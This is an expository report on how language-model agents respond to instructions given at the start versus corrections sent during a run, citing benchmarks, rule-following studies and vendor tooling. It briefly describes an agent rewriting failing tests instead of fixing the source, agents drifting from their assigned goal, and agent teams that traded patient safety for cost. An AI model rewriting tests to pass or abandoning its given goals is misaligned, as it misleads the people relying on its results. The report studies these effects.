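# Correcting language-model agents during a run compared with instructing them at the start

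## Agents, instructions and feedback: the basic terms

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, takes an action through a tool (such as a shell command, a web search or a file edit), reads the result, and repeats until it stops calling tools. People can guide it by writing instructions before it starts, or by sending it messages while it works, after seeing some of what it has done. An agent can also review its own work without outside help. Since 2023, researchers have compared these options in many experiments, mostly on coding, web, question-answering and household-simulation tasks. The comparisons are easy to misread because papers use words like "feedback" and "correction" for different things.

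### One task, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes a small job in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then writes a short closing message with no tool request, which ends the loop.

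A run is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and results (a "trajectory" in research papers), and a step is one pass through the loop. Anthropic calls a single pass a "turn", but *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between the user's request and the final reply. Counts of turns from different sources may therefore not be comparable.

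The context is the text that the model receives at each step. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the initial prompt contains a system message, descriptions of the tools, general instructions for the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing rules, the current directory and, last, the user's request. After each action the program appends the tool's output and sends the model the whole text again, so every prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. When the text nears the limit of what the model can handle in one call, known as the context window, the program replaces it with something shorter, typically a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a run may be lost when this happens, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the program re-inserts with every request.

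Guidance can enter the auth.ts run at several points. Before the first step, a rule file can forbid changes to the tests. A hook, a small program that runs before or after a tool call, can block an edit, and the agent then receives a rejection message instead of a result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts a note when a file the agent has read changes on disk. A person can also type a correction while the agent is working, and the agent reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish, before its next step.

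Front-loading means putting all the guidance in the initial prompt. A mid-run message is text that a person or program inserts after the agent has started and before it has finished. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) define this precisely enough to test experimentally. In their setup, a mechanism reads the task and the first *t* steps, then either writes one message or abstains. Any message is added to the context before step *t* + 1, and the agent then continues as usual.

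Initial instructions and mid-run corrections both reach the model as text in its context. They differ in where the text appears and in what its author could know when writing it. A correction inserted after step 30 appears right next to the decision it concerns, and its author may have seen all 30 steps. But a message can also be inserted there without its author having seen any of them, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mistaking the effect of a message's position for the effect of its author's knowledge, or vice versa.

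### Open and closed loops

Control engineers have older terms for a similar contrast. An open-loop controller fixes its action in advance, without measuring the result. A cruise control that locked the throttle would be open-loop, and the car would slow down on every hill. A closed-loop cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference.

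It is tempting to call front-loading open-loop and mid-run correction closed-loop. For agents this is at least half wrong. Front-loaded instructions stay fixed, but the actions do not: in the auth.ts example the agent chose its edit after reading the failures, and nobody had corrected anything. Some notation from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, makes the point exact. At step *t* the agent has the context

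*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and it picks its next action from a distribution π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). An open-loop agent would have to pick the whole sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … from *c*₁ alone. A mid-run message *m* is one more entry in the context, so the agent picks from π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ, *m*) instead. An experiment on mid-run messages therefore usually compares one closed loop with another, and the thing to find out is what *m* adds for an agent that already reads its own tool output. If the agent could have learned the same thing by running one more command, the answer may be "not much".

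*CyberCorrect* (2026) applies the engineering terms to models that revise their own answers. The model is the plant (the thing under control), an error detector is the sensor, a repair prompt is the control input, and overshoot is a correction that damages content that was right. The analogy fits less well for the setpoint (the target value). A driver can pick a speed and compare it with the speedometer reading, but the correct answer to a coding task can't be set in advance like a speed, and CyberCorrect's detector has to estimate the error without a reference answer.

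The loop dates from 2022. *Inner Monologue* (2022) continually added feedback from the surroundings to the prompt of a language model planning a robot's actions. In ReAct, the model writes free-form thoughts between its actions, and these thoughts join the observations in the context. The idea spread widely. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced ReAct's gains on household tasks to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand. If that is right, some of ReAct's early success came from examples supplied before the run began.

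Three methods from 2023 added a deliberate feedback step:

- Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent write a short reflection on a failed attempt and keep it in memory for the next attempt at the same task.
- Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model draft an answer, criticise the draft and revise it, for up to four iterations.
- Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had a model check its answer with a search engine or a code interpreter and then revise in the light of what came back.

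None of these is a mid-run correction in the sense used here, because Reflexion acts between runs and the other two revise a finished draft. Their results also drew objections, notably that some of the gains depended on access to the correct answers. The closest early example is in an appendix to ReAct, where a person got a failing run of a household task to succeed by deleting a false sentence from one of the agent's thoughts and adding hints to another. Yao and colleagues show only this case and leave systematic study to later work.

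### What a mid-run message can carry

Suppose the agent in the auth.ts run reacts to the three failures by starting to rewrite the tests. A message sent at that point could contain any of the following.

- A reminder: "The project rules forbid changes to the tests." The sentence was already in the initial prompt, so the agent gains position and emphasis but no knowledge.
- A verdict: "That edit is wrong." This is about the present run, but it gives no reason and no remedy.
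- New information: "The failures began when the login token's lifetime changed." The agent had not seen this and might not have found it.
- A ready-made next action: "Undo the edit, open auth.ts and restore the old lifetime." The agent only has to carry it out.

Someone could write the reminder before the run starts and hold it back until it applies, but the verdict requires a person or program to have looked at what the agent did. A message counts as a correction when it responds to what the agent did in the current run, whatever else it contains.

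Real messages usually combine several kinds of content, as do three of the four mechanisms that Li and colleagues tested. Their critic re-examines the run in a restored copy of the environment and sends a critique with a corrected next action, which combines a verdict, possibly new information, and an instruction. Their memory-based adviser sends a diagnosis and suggested actions, followed by a note on common failures prepared before the run. Their reflection mechanism has the agent's own model compare the current state with the goal, and instructs it to do the same before every later action. Only the stronger-model mechanism comes close to a single kind, because a more capable model writes the next action with its reasoning and the agent executes that action as given. So when an experiment finds that critic feedback helps, it is usually unclear which part of the feedback made the difference.

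In one experiment in *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues varied only the content of the feedback. They compared specific feedback, which names the fault and proposes a change, with generic feedback, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and with no feedback. For rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, the scores were 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For speeding up programs, they were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Specificity mattered a great deal for the first task and barely for the second. These were 2023 models revising short texts, so there is little reason to expect effects of the same size in present-day agents, but the benefit of specific feedback may still vary by task.

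### Where feedback comes from

Feedback with the same wording can come from sources of very different reliability. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates feedback that comes from the model alone from feedback that draws on people, other models, or tools and reference works. In the coding example, the model might reread its own edit, run the tests, receive a review from a second model, or get a comment from a colleague. This report uses "self-correction" only for the first, where the same model revises its work with no outside evidence about whether that work is right, and calls the other three "external feedback".

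Feedback can also come from the known correct answer, which experimenters have because they need it for scoring. Some use it to guide the revision as well, for instance by ending the revision as soon as the answer is right. Researchers call this oracle feedback. It is often unavailable in practice, because someone who already had the answer would seldom need the agent.

*CRITIC* provides a rare comparison of different kinds of feedback on the same questions. Gou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 500 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering set described below, step by step, and 32.7% of its answers were correct. Accuracy was 33.1% after the model revised its answers using evidence generated from its own memory, and 40.3% when it used a real search engine instead. It reached 44.3% when the researchers also used the known answers to limit revision to wrong answers. This last step added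 no new facts about the questions and only kept the model from revising answers that were already correct.

A test suite can be either ordinary external feedback or an oracle. Tests that ship with the project or that the agent writes are ordinary external feedback. The hidden tests a benchmark uses to score the final result are a form of the known answer, so an experiment that shows the agent their output gives it an oracle.

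### The benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. These ones recur in the experiments on correction:

- SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software. Jimenez and colleagues built it, in *SWE-bench* (2023), from 2,294 GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the old code, and it succeeds if hidden tests pass, including some that failed before the original developers' fix.
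- SWE-bench also has variants. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists a 300-task Lite subset and a Multilingual set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 code repositories, some of which would take a professional days.
- Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. As *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it, each comes with an instruction, an isolated environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.
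- ALFWorld is a text game in a simulated household, with goals such as finding a spatula or cooling a tomato. One task can take more than 50 steps.
- AppWorld has an agent write code that operates simulated apps, and unit tests check the state in which it leaves them.
- WebShop has an agent buy a product that matches a written request, in a mock shop with 1.18 million items.
- HotPotQA has questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
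- GAIA sets questions for a general assistant that typically need web browsing, file reading and several steps of tool use, and that have short, checkable answers.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from across the academic subjects.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Both problems probably make experiments on correction harder to interpret too, because good advice cannot make a run pass when the tests reject its correct solution, and a model that remembers the fix needs little advice.

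The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Differences between success rates are in percentage points. In *ReAct*, the agent solved 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with written thoughts and 45% without them, using the best of six prompts in each case. That is a gain of 26 percentage points, or 58% relative to the lower figure. In papers, "an absolute improvement of 26%" means 26 percentage points. The average with thoughts was 57%, so the choice of prompt alone accounted for a 14-point difference.

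A one-point difference means almost nothing on a small test set. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a baseline that solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 58.33%, and one more solved task would have added 2.8 points. The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. WebShop reports both a success rate, which counts only purchases that meet every requirement, and an average score, which gives partial credit. When Yao and colleagues added thoughts to their shopping agent, the success rate rose by 9.9 points and the average score by only 4.3.

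## What instructions given at the start can and cannot do

### The case for front-loading

Someone who wants to stop an agent from rewriting failing tests could put this rule in the initial prompt: "If a test fails, change the source and leave the test alone." A prompt can hold any number of such conditional rules. Suppose a monitor chooses each message solely from the agent's context, so that *m* = *f*(*c*ₜ) for some function *f*. The initial prompt could then describe *f*, and an agent that followed the description perfectly would act at every step as if it had just received the monitor's message. On this view, a correction that draws only on what the agent has already seen supplies an instruction that the prompt left out. Instructing the agent at the start also takes less effort, since nobody has to watch the run.

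The argument doesn't cover messages whose author knows something the agent can't see, such as a colleague who remembers why the login token's lifetime changed. For everything else it needs three premises:

- People can foresee the events that matter, and know in advance what the agent should do about them.
- The rules fit. The text has to fit in the context window, which is usually easy, and the model has to be able to follow that many rules at once, which is harder.
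- The agent still follows a rule when its condition finally arises, perhaps dozens of steps later.

### All at once or a piece at a time

The best-known evidence for front-loading comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that together carry the same information. One instruction is an arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs. Its first shard contains only the question of how long he needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later shards give how many he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per message.

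Fifteen models received the instructions in three forms: the original text in one message, all the shards in one message as a bulleted list, and the shards spread over a conversation. The list served to measure the effect of the rewording. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list but lost 39% of it in the conversations. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic.

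Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues simulated each case ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored only 16% lower than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer before they had the facts, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on their own wrong answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction over two messages was enough to cause this. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in a conversation but had only one try at the full instruction (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper).

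Newer models lose less accuracy when instructions arrive piecemeal, but the loss is still large. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and found gaps of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with the full instruction but didn't have the smallest gap, so doing well with complete instructions doesn't guarantee doing well with piecemeal ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same three conditions to systems that look up documents before answering, and found that rewording the instructions and spreading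 them out each hurt performance.

These experiments support front-loading over correction less strongly than they appear to. The simulated user holds back requirements that existed from the outset, then reveals them shard by shard without reviewing the model's work. The experiments therefore give a strong reason to state every known requirement at the start, but only a weak reason to expect harm from correcting an agent that had the full instruction all along. The models also could not look up what was missing, whereas an agent with tools often can.

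One part of the mechanism could carry over to agents, because an agent's earlier mistakes also stay in its context. Li, Li and colleagues tested this by replacing all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a small gain next to gaps of 14 to 22 points. Among the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Earlier replies can evidently cause errors, but they often contain work the model needs.

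### Written rules against competing influences

An instruction competes with whatever else the agent reads. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a new instruction contradicts the existing code. They had coding agents add a feature to a small web application. Two implementations would pass the tests equally well, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. All the comparable existing files used one, and the researchers wanted the other.

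The agents received guidance only in the initial task description. Without any, they produced working code of the desired kind in 0 of 60 trials, compared with 38 when given a code example and 59 when given a written rule. The rule also included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code, which the example lacked, so some of the rule's advantage may come from that statement rather than from being in words. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file that the agent loads at the start had a similar effect, raising the count from 0 to 117 of 120.

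These figures are impressive because existing code strongly influences agents. In an earlier stage of the same study, agents copied the surrounding code instead of making their usual choice in 359 of 360 trials, although that stage's task description did ask them to follow existing conventions. But this was also about the easiest case for instructions given at the start, because the researchers knew exactly which conflict would arise, one rule settled it, and the agent had a single small feature to write.

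In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of one Claude model, a manager and eight coders, build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible on the data supplied. The stronger models leaned towards catching cases when working alone and towards saving money when working in teams. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's.

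In some teams, the manager gave the coders a safety specification at the start, before dividing up the work. In others, a reviewer had to approve each coder's piece before the coder could finish, which is a form of mid-run correction. Reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The specification raised the share of cases caught by about 15 points on average across the models, but unevenly. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, added about 26 points. Combining the specification with a safety lead added about 32 points, and no other arrangement worked as dependably.

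Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and found that the specification had no visible effect on how often agents tested the finished program or noticed the patients it missed. The specification probably just made each coder more cautious. The safety lead did bring more testing and more repairs. The manager appointed the lead when handing out the tasks, so the most effective instruction given at the start was to check the result later. The experiment therefore doesn't simply show that instructions work better than feedback. A second task, a news recommender, gave a similar ranking with smaller gaps. All the models were Anthropic's, and the score rewards caution, so it isn't a measure of general competence.

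### Foreseeing what the agent will need

Writing the right rule is harder when no experimenter has chosen the problem in advance. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five system prompts for code generation, each adding a sensible-sounding rule to the previous prompt: match the function's signature, handle invalid inputs, think step by step, cover edge cases. Across four fairly small models and two programming languages, adding rules did not steadily improve correctness, and the same rule could help in one setting and hurt in another.

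For coding agents, this kind of advice usually goes into a file such as AGENTS.md, which explains how a project works and how to test it. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, review two earlier studies of such files. One, which did not measure correctness, found that carefully edited files cut running time by 28.6%. The other found that files written by a language model lowered the share of solved tasks by about 3%. In that second study, agents used a tool 160 times more often when the file named it, and they followed instructions literally even when doing so didn't help. The problem was the files' content, which did not match what the agents needed.

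Shepard and Albrecht think the file's effect depends on how it is produced. In their procedure, a language model invents ten small bug-fixing tasks for a project, attempts each in a single reply using the current guidance, judges the attempts, and revises the guidance where it fell short. Three to five rounds yield a file of at most 3,000 characters. The tuning used no tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, a small open model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) solved 33.0% of tasks with the refined file, 28.3% with the generic file the procedure started from, and 25.5% with no guidance.

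The details show what the file contributed. With it, the agent produced a usable patch for 14.5 points more of the tasks than with no guidance, but the share of usable patches that were correct stayed at about 59%. In other words, the guidance helped the agent find the right place in the code and did little for the quality of its edits. (The refined files were also 63% longer than the generic ones, and the experiment can't fully separate length from content.)

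The benefit also depended on the model and on the step budget, which is the number of steps the agent may take. Different kinds of guidance began to help at different budgets, while the unguided agent soon stopped gaining from extra steps. Guidance that suited one model disrupted another model's loop. Advice that is true of the code may therefore still be wrong for a particular agent with a particular step budget, so the author of a prompt has to foresee these as well as the task.

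The same applies to expert advice. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled a set of procedures from past failures in formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. They then had agents write specifications for 31 short programs in a language whose familiar symbols had changed meaning, so that a minus sign could mean addition. Every agent received the complete acceptance rules at the start. Some also received generic advice, and others received an equally long extract from the expert procedures.

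GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 15 programs with the rules alone, 15 with generic advice and 19 with the procedures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 17, 18 and 16, respectively. All the differences are compatible with zero, but the test was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the interval for Luna's gain from the procedures over the rules alone runs from −9.7 to 35.5 percentage points. DeepSeek hit its spending limit in 23 of the 31 trials with the procedures, against 14 in each of the other conditions, so following the procedures may have used up money it needed for the proofs. Luna covered every required input on one program only when it had the procedures, but on another program it left inputs out only when it had them.

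### How many rules a model can follow

Estimates of how many rules a model can follow at once range from three to several dozen, mostly because studies measure different things. If a model follows each of *k* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.95, that is 60% for ten rules and 14% for 38. A model that rarely breaks any particular rule can therefore still break at least one in most answers when it has many to follow.

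Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how often a model followed individual rules. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the share of answers that met every constraint. That share fell below 50% at seven constraints for the strongest of 15 models, and at three or fewer for twelve of the models. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight. If failures were independent, less than 0.1% of answers would have met all eight, so failures seem to cluster in particular answers or models.

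In other tests, performance dropped at different numbers of instructions. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models did distinctly worse beyond 15 constraints. Some models favoured the constraints early in the list and others the late ones, so no ordering suits them all. In a 2025 benchmark called IFScale, the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 simple instructions, each to include a given word in a report. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models on IFScale performed stably up to some number of instructions, then declined more sharply. Someone who keeps adding to a rule file may therefore see no harm from each addition until the file passes that number.

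These figures are imperfect evidence against front-loading, because the tests make most or all rules apply to every answer, whereas in a file of fifty "if" rules perhaps two apply at any given step. Having so few active rules ought to make them easier to obey, but the agent also has to notice when a condition holds, which tests with unconditional rules don't measure. The closest evidence is AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark that takes its instructions, including conditional ones, from real agent applications. Kutomanov reports that the best model tested on it fully followed fewer than 30% of these long instructions. Later models probably do better, but they would need to do much better for an author to rely on a long conditional rulebook.

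### Whether the agent still follows a rule later

An agent can also follow a rule less reliably as the run goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a rule file with an instruction to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. The comment never appeared without the rule, so its presence showed that the agent had followed the rule. Over 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance showed no detectable change with the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it, or the presence of a contradictory rule in a second file. The evidence that length doesn't matter is fairly strong, but for position McMillan only failed to detect an effect.

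This is compatible with the studies of instruction count, because the instructions in a 500-line file do not all apply to the same line of code. An agent can still follow one simple rule among a lot of other text.

Compliance did depend on how much the agent had already written. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function, though much of the drop came in the first three or four functions, and only two of the three longer tasks showed it. At a steady rate, that decline would take an agent from 95% compliance at the first function to 89% at the sixteenth. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, so it needs a fresh experiment. The choice of task affected compliance more than anything in the file did, with two of the tasks differing by 26.2 points.

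Models seem to follow instructions less reliably in longer exchanges with more rules. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark of 50-turn conversations that Kutomanov also summarises, accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% with several constraints at once, and by more than 40% when they were introduced one after another. The effects of more rules and a longer run thus seem to compound, which is a problem for a comprehensive rulebook on a long task. Summarising a long context can also drop early instructions. Repeating a rule later is an obvious remedy, but the rule is then no longer given only at the start.

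### Learning the rules from earlier runs

The author of a prompt doesn't have to foresee everything by thinking hard. Earlier runs show where agents go wrong, and the lessons can go into the prompt for later ones. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, do this with a method called localized in-context learning. Their simplest task is to plan a route between two rooms on an 8×8 grid without walking through walls. The method works as follows:

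1. The model plans a route for a training problem and writes out its reasoning as a series of small function calls, such as one that lists the legal moves from a given square.
2. A simulator follows the route and finds the first illegal move. It ignores later errors, because after an illegal move the model's position no longer means anything.
3. The simulator supplies the correct output for the call that went wrong, for instance that the legal moves from square (3,4) are north and south.
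4. That single input and output goes into the prompt as an example, and the process repeats with further training problems.

After training, the prompt stays fixed and the simulator is no longer used. The results below are for the model DeepSeek V3. A route is valid if it breaks no rules, and successful if it also reaches its goal.

| What the model had | Valid routes | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
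| Task description only | 16% | 0% |
| 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions | 21% | 9% |
| Five attempts and a majority vote | 59% | 45% |
| The function-call format without corrections | 40% | 33% |
| The same format with 2,000 characters of corrections from 60 training problems | 89% | 89% |

The short corrections did far better than complete solutions totaling ten times as much text. Kumar and Cohen suggest that a full solution shows that a route works but leaves the model to infer why each step is legal, whereas a correction states the missing fact directly. The comparison with majority voting is less fair, since voting never had access to the simulator's answers. The setting also favors the method, because the problems differ in their start and goal, so a fact about the walls learned on one is still true on the next. An agent fixing bugs in an unfamiliar project can reuse less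 of what it learned on earlier tasks.

Still, this changes the argument about foresight. Each example in the final prompt began as feedback on a particular error and now works as an instruction given at the start. Reflexion also carries lessons forward, but to another attempt at the same task, while these examples help with new tasks. However, the method needs a reliable source of corrections during training, and its results got worse as Kumar and Cohen made the corrections less accurate.

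Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, tried something similar on the database queries that Laban and colleagues had split into shards. One model commented on each turn of past conversations, and another used the comments to rewrite the initial prompt. Over five rounds, average accuracy across five models rose from 33.3% to 47.7%. When the same models received the whole question at once, they reached 74.3%. The rewritten prompts therefore closed only about a third of the gap between receiving the requirements gradually and having them all at the start.

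## Repeating an instruction at the moment it applies

An agent may follow a rule at step 2 and break it at step 40. The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. If a reminder that adds no new information helps, it does so either because it comes later in the run or because the agent reads the rule twice. Corrections also come late in the run, so the size of this effect matters when judging how much they help.

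### Why a later position might help, and what it costs

The usual explanation is that models give more weight to text near the end of the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the coding agent OpenDev, gives the example of an instruction to run the tests after every edit. The agent complies at first but stops after about 20 tool calls, when the instruction is followed by a long stretch of file contents and command output. OpenDev's developers saw such lapses consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

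Their program now detects eight situations, such as five file reads in a row or an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list. When one occurs, the program adds a short message at the end of the model's input before its next step. The developers label it as a user message because they found that agents complied less often with system messages. They give no figures for any of this.

An agent may stop following a rule because it copies its own recent behaviour, as well as because the rule is far back in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it received at the start. They had GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, continue from the action history of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, and vice versa. GPT-4o mini then drifted less and Claude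 drifted more, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. If agents do copy their own recent behaviour, a reminder has to counteract that influence as well as restate the rule closer to the decision.

The same ambiguity affects *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026). In a scripted debugging session, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, while it always included a required incident number. The ban may have received less attention as the context grew, but the earlier replies were also examples to copy, both of including the number and of using bullet points. Not every prohibition faded. Mistral obeyed a ban on the word "however" in at least 90% of trials throughout, and Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in the same sessions. Gamage recommends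 repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, and states that this restores compliance, but the experiment did not test it.

Each reminder also uses some context, though usually little. The larger problem is that a reminder repeated too often stops helping. In early versions of OpenDev, some reminders appeared at every step, and the agent began to loop on the reminder itself. The program now sends at most two reminders about unfinished to-do items and three about recovering from an error, then lets the agent carry on even if it hasn't responded.

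### Replit's decision-time guidance

Replit makes an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In January 2026 the company described how it guides this agent during long sessions. ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), a third-party summary, describes an early experiment in which Replit's engineers put the same short prompt, encouraging the agent to call several tools in parallel, either in the system prompt or at the end of the context. The agent made 15% more tool calls per loop when the prompt was at the end.

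This shows that the agent did more of what the prompt asked, but it may not have completed more tasks. Extra calls can save time or waste it, and the summary gives no success rates.

After the third or fourth reminder, adding more at the end helped less and sometimes made things worse. A reminder not to use mock data (invented placeholder data) worked less well alongside three or more others. The reminders also competed with the user's messages.

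Replit's answer was to insert messages selectively. Before each step, a small, cheap model reads the user's messages, recent tool results and error patterns, and chooses which of several hundred short messages to insert, if any. An inserted message disappears from the context after the agent's next action. Because the system prompt never changes, the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Replit says this costs 90% less than rewriting the system prompt at every step, though rewriting the prompt is more expensive than leaving it alone.

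Replit tunes the selector to send too many messages rather than too few, reasoning that the agent ignores those that don't apply. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding that reminders compete with each other, though irrelevant messages may do harm only when there are several at once. Many of the messages also do more than repeat instructions, such as alerting the agent to a new error log or telling it to consult a different model when it seems stuck. So even if the whole system improves reliability, as Replit reports without figures, repetition may account for only part of the improvement.

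### Strands steering hooks

Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, has steering hooks that run before a tool call or after a reply. A hook either lets the call or reply through or cancels it and returns feedback on what to change. Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* compares five versions of an agent that renews library books. The agent has to check that nobody has recalled the book, use the right library card, renew for at most 30 days, send a confirmation and stay cheerful. Each version went through six scenarios 100 times, including one with a recalled book, one with a wrong card number and one in which the user asks the agent to be rude.

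| Version | Runs passed | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 |
| Short list of rules in the prompt | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 |
| Detailed procedure in the prompt | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 |
| Steering hooks | 100% | 3,346 | 598 |
| Fixed workflow of separate agents | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 |

The detailed procedure failed in one run out of 600 and steering in none, so the experiment shows no clear difference in accuracy between steering and a good initial prompt. The procedure used about three times as many input tokens, but the difference in cost may be smaller because providers can cache an unchanging prompt. The fixed workflow's low score comes almost entirely from one scenario, in which the user only asks which books they have and the workflow has no path for the question.

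The 17.5-point gain over the short rules is the combined effect of several measures, not of reminders alone. The hooks also cancel the faulty call and, if the card is wrong, supply the right number. A separate hard policy enforces the 30-day limit, and a second language model rejects replies with the wrong tone. With the short rules, the agent skipped the recall check in 43% of the failed runs and forgot the confirmation in 40%, which might suggest a need for reminders. Both Replit and Strands were also testing their own products, on behaviours they had chosen themselves.

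### Experiments that keep the wording fixed

Researchers elsewhere have moved an instruction without changing its words, and the effects have no consistent direction:

- *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) placed a one-line instruction before or after competition maths questions. Scores changed by less than two percentage points.
- *Prompt Design at Scale* moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, just ahead of the task. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and did not clearly change for Sonnet 5.
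- *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measured how often small models abandon a correct answer when the user argues against it. An instruction to reply with a single letter stood either in the original question or in the user's later objection. With the instruction in the question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on 36 questions.

Better compliance can come with worse results. *SCOPE* (2025) compared different places to put an agent's guidelines on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent made 1,000 errors and solved 41.2% of tasks with the guidelines in the user prompt. It made more errors (1,461) but solved more tasks (46.1%) with them in the system prompt. *SCOPE* suggests that agents followed the guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped exploring early. The guidelines may also have been worded differently in the two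 versions, because SCOPE revises them as it goes.

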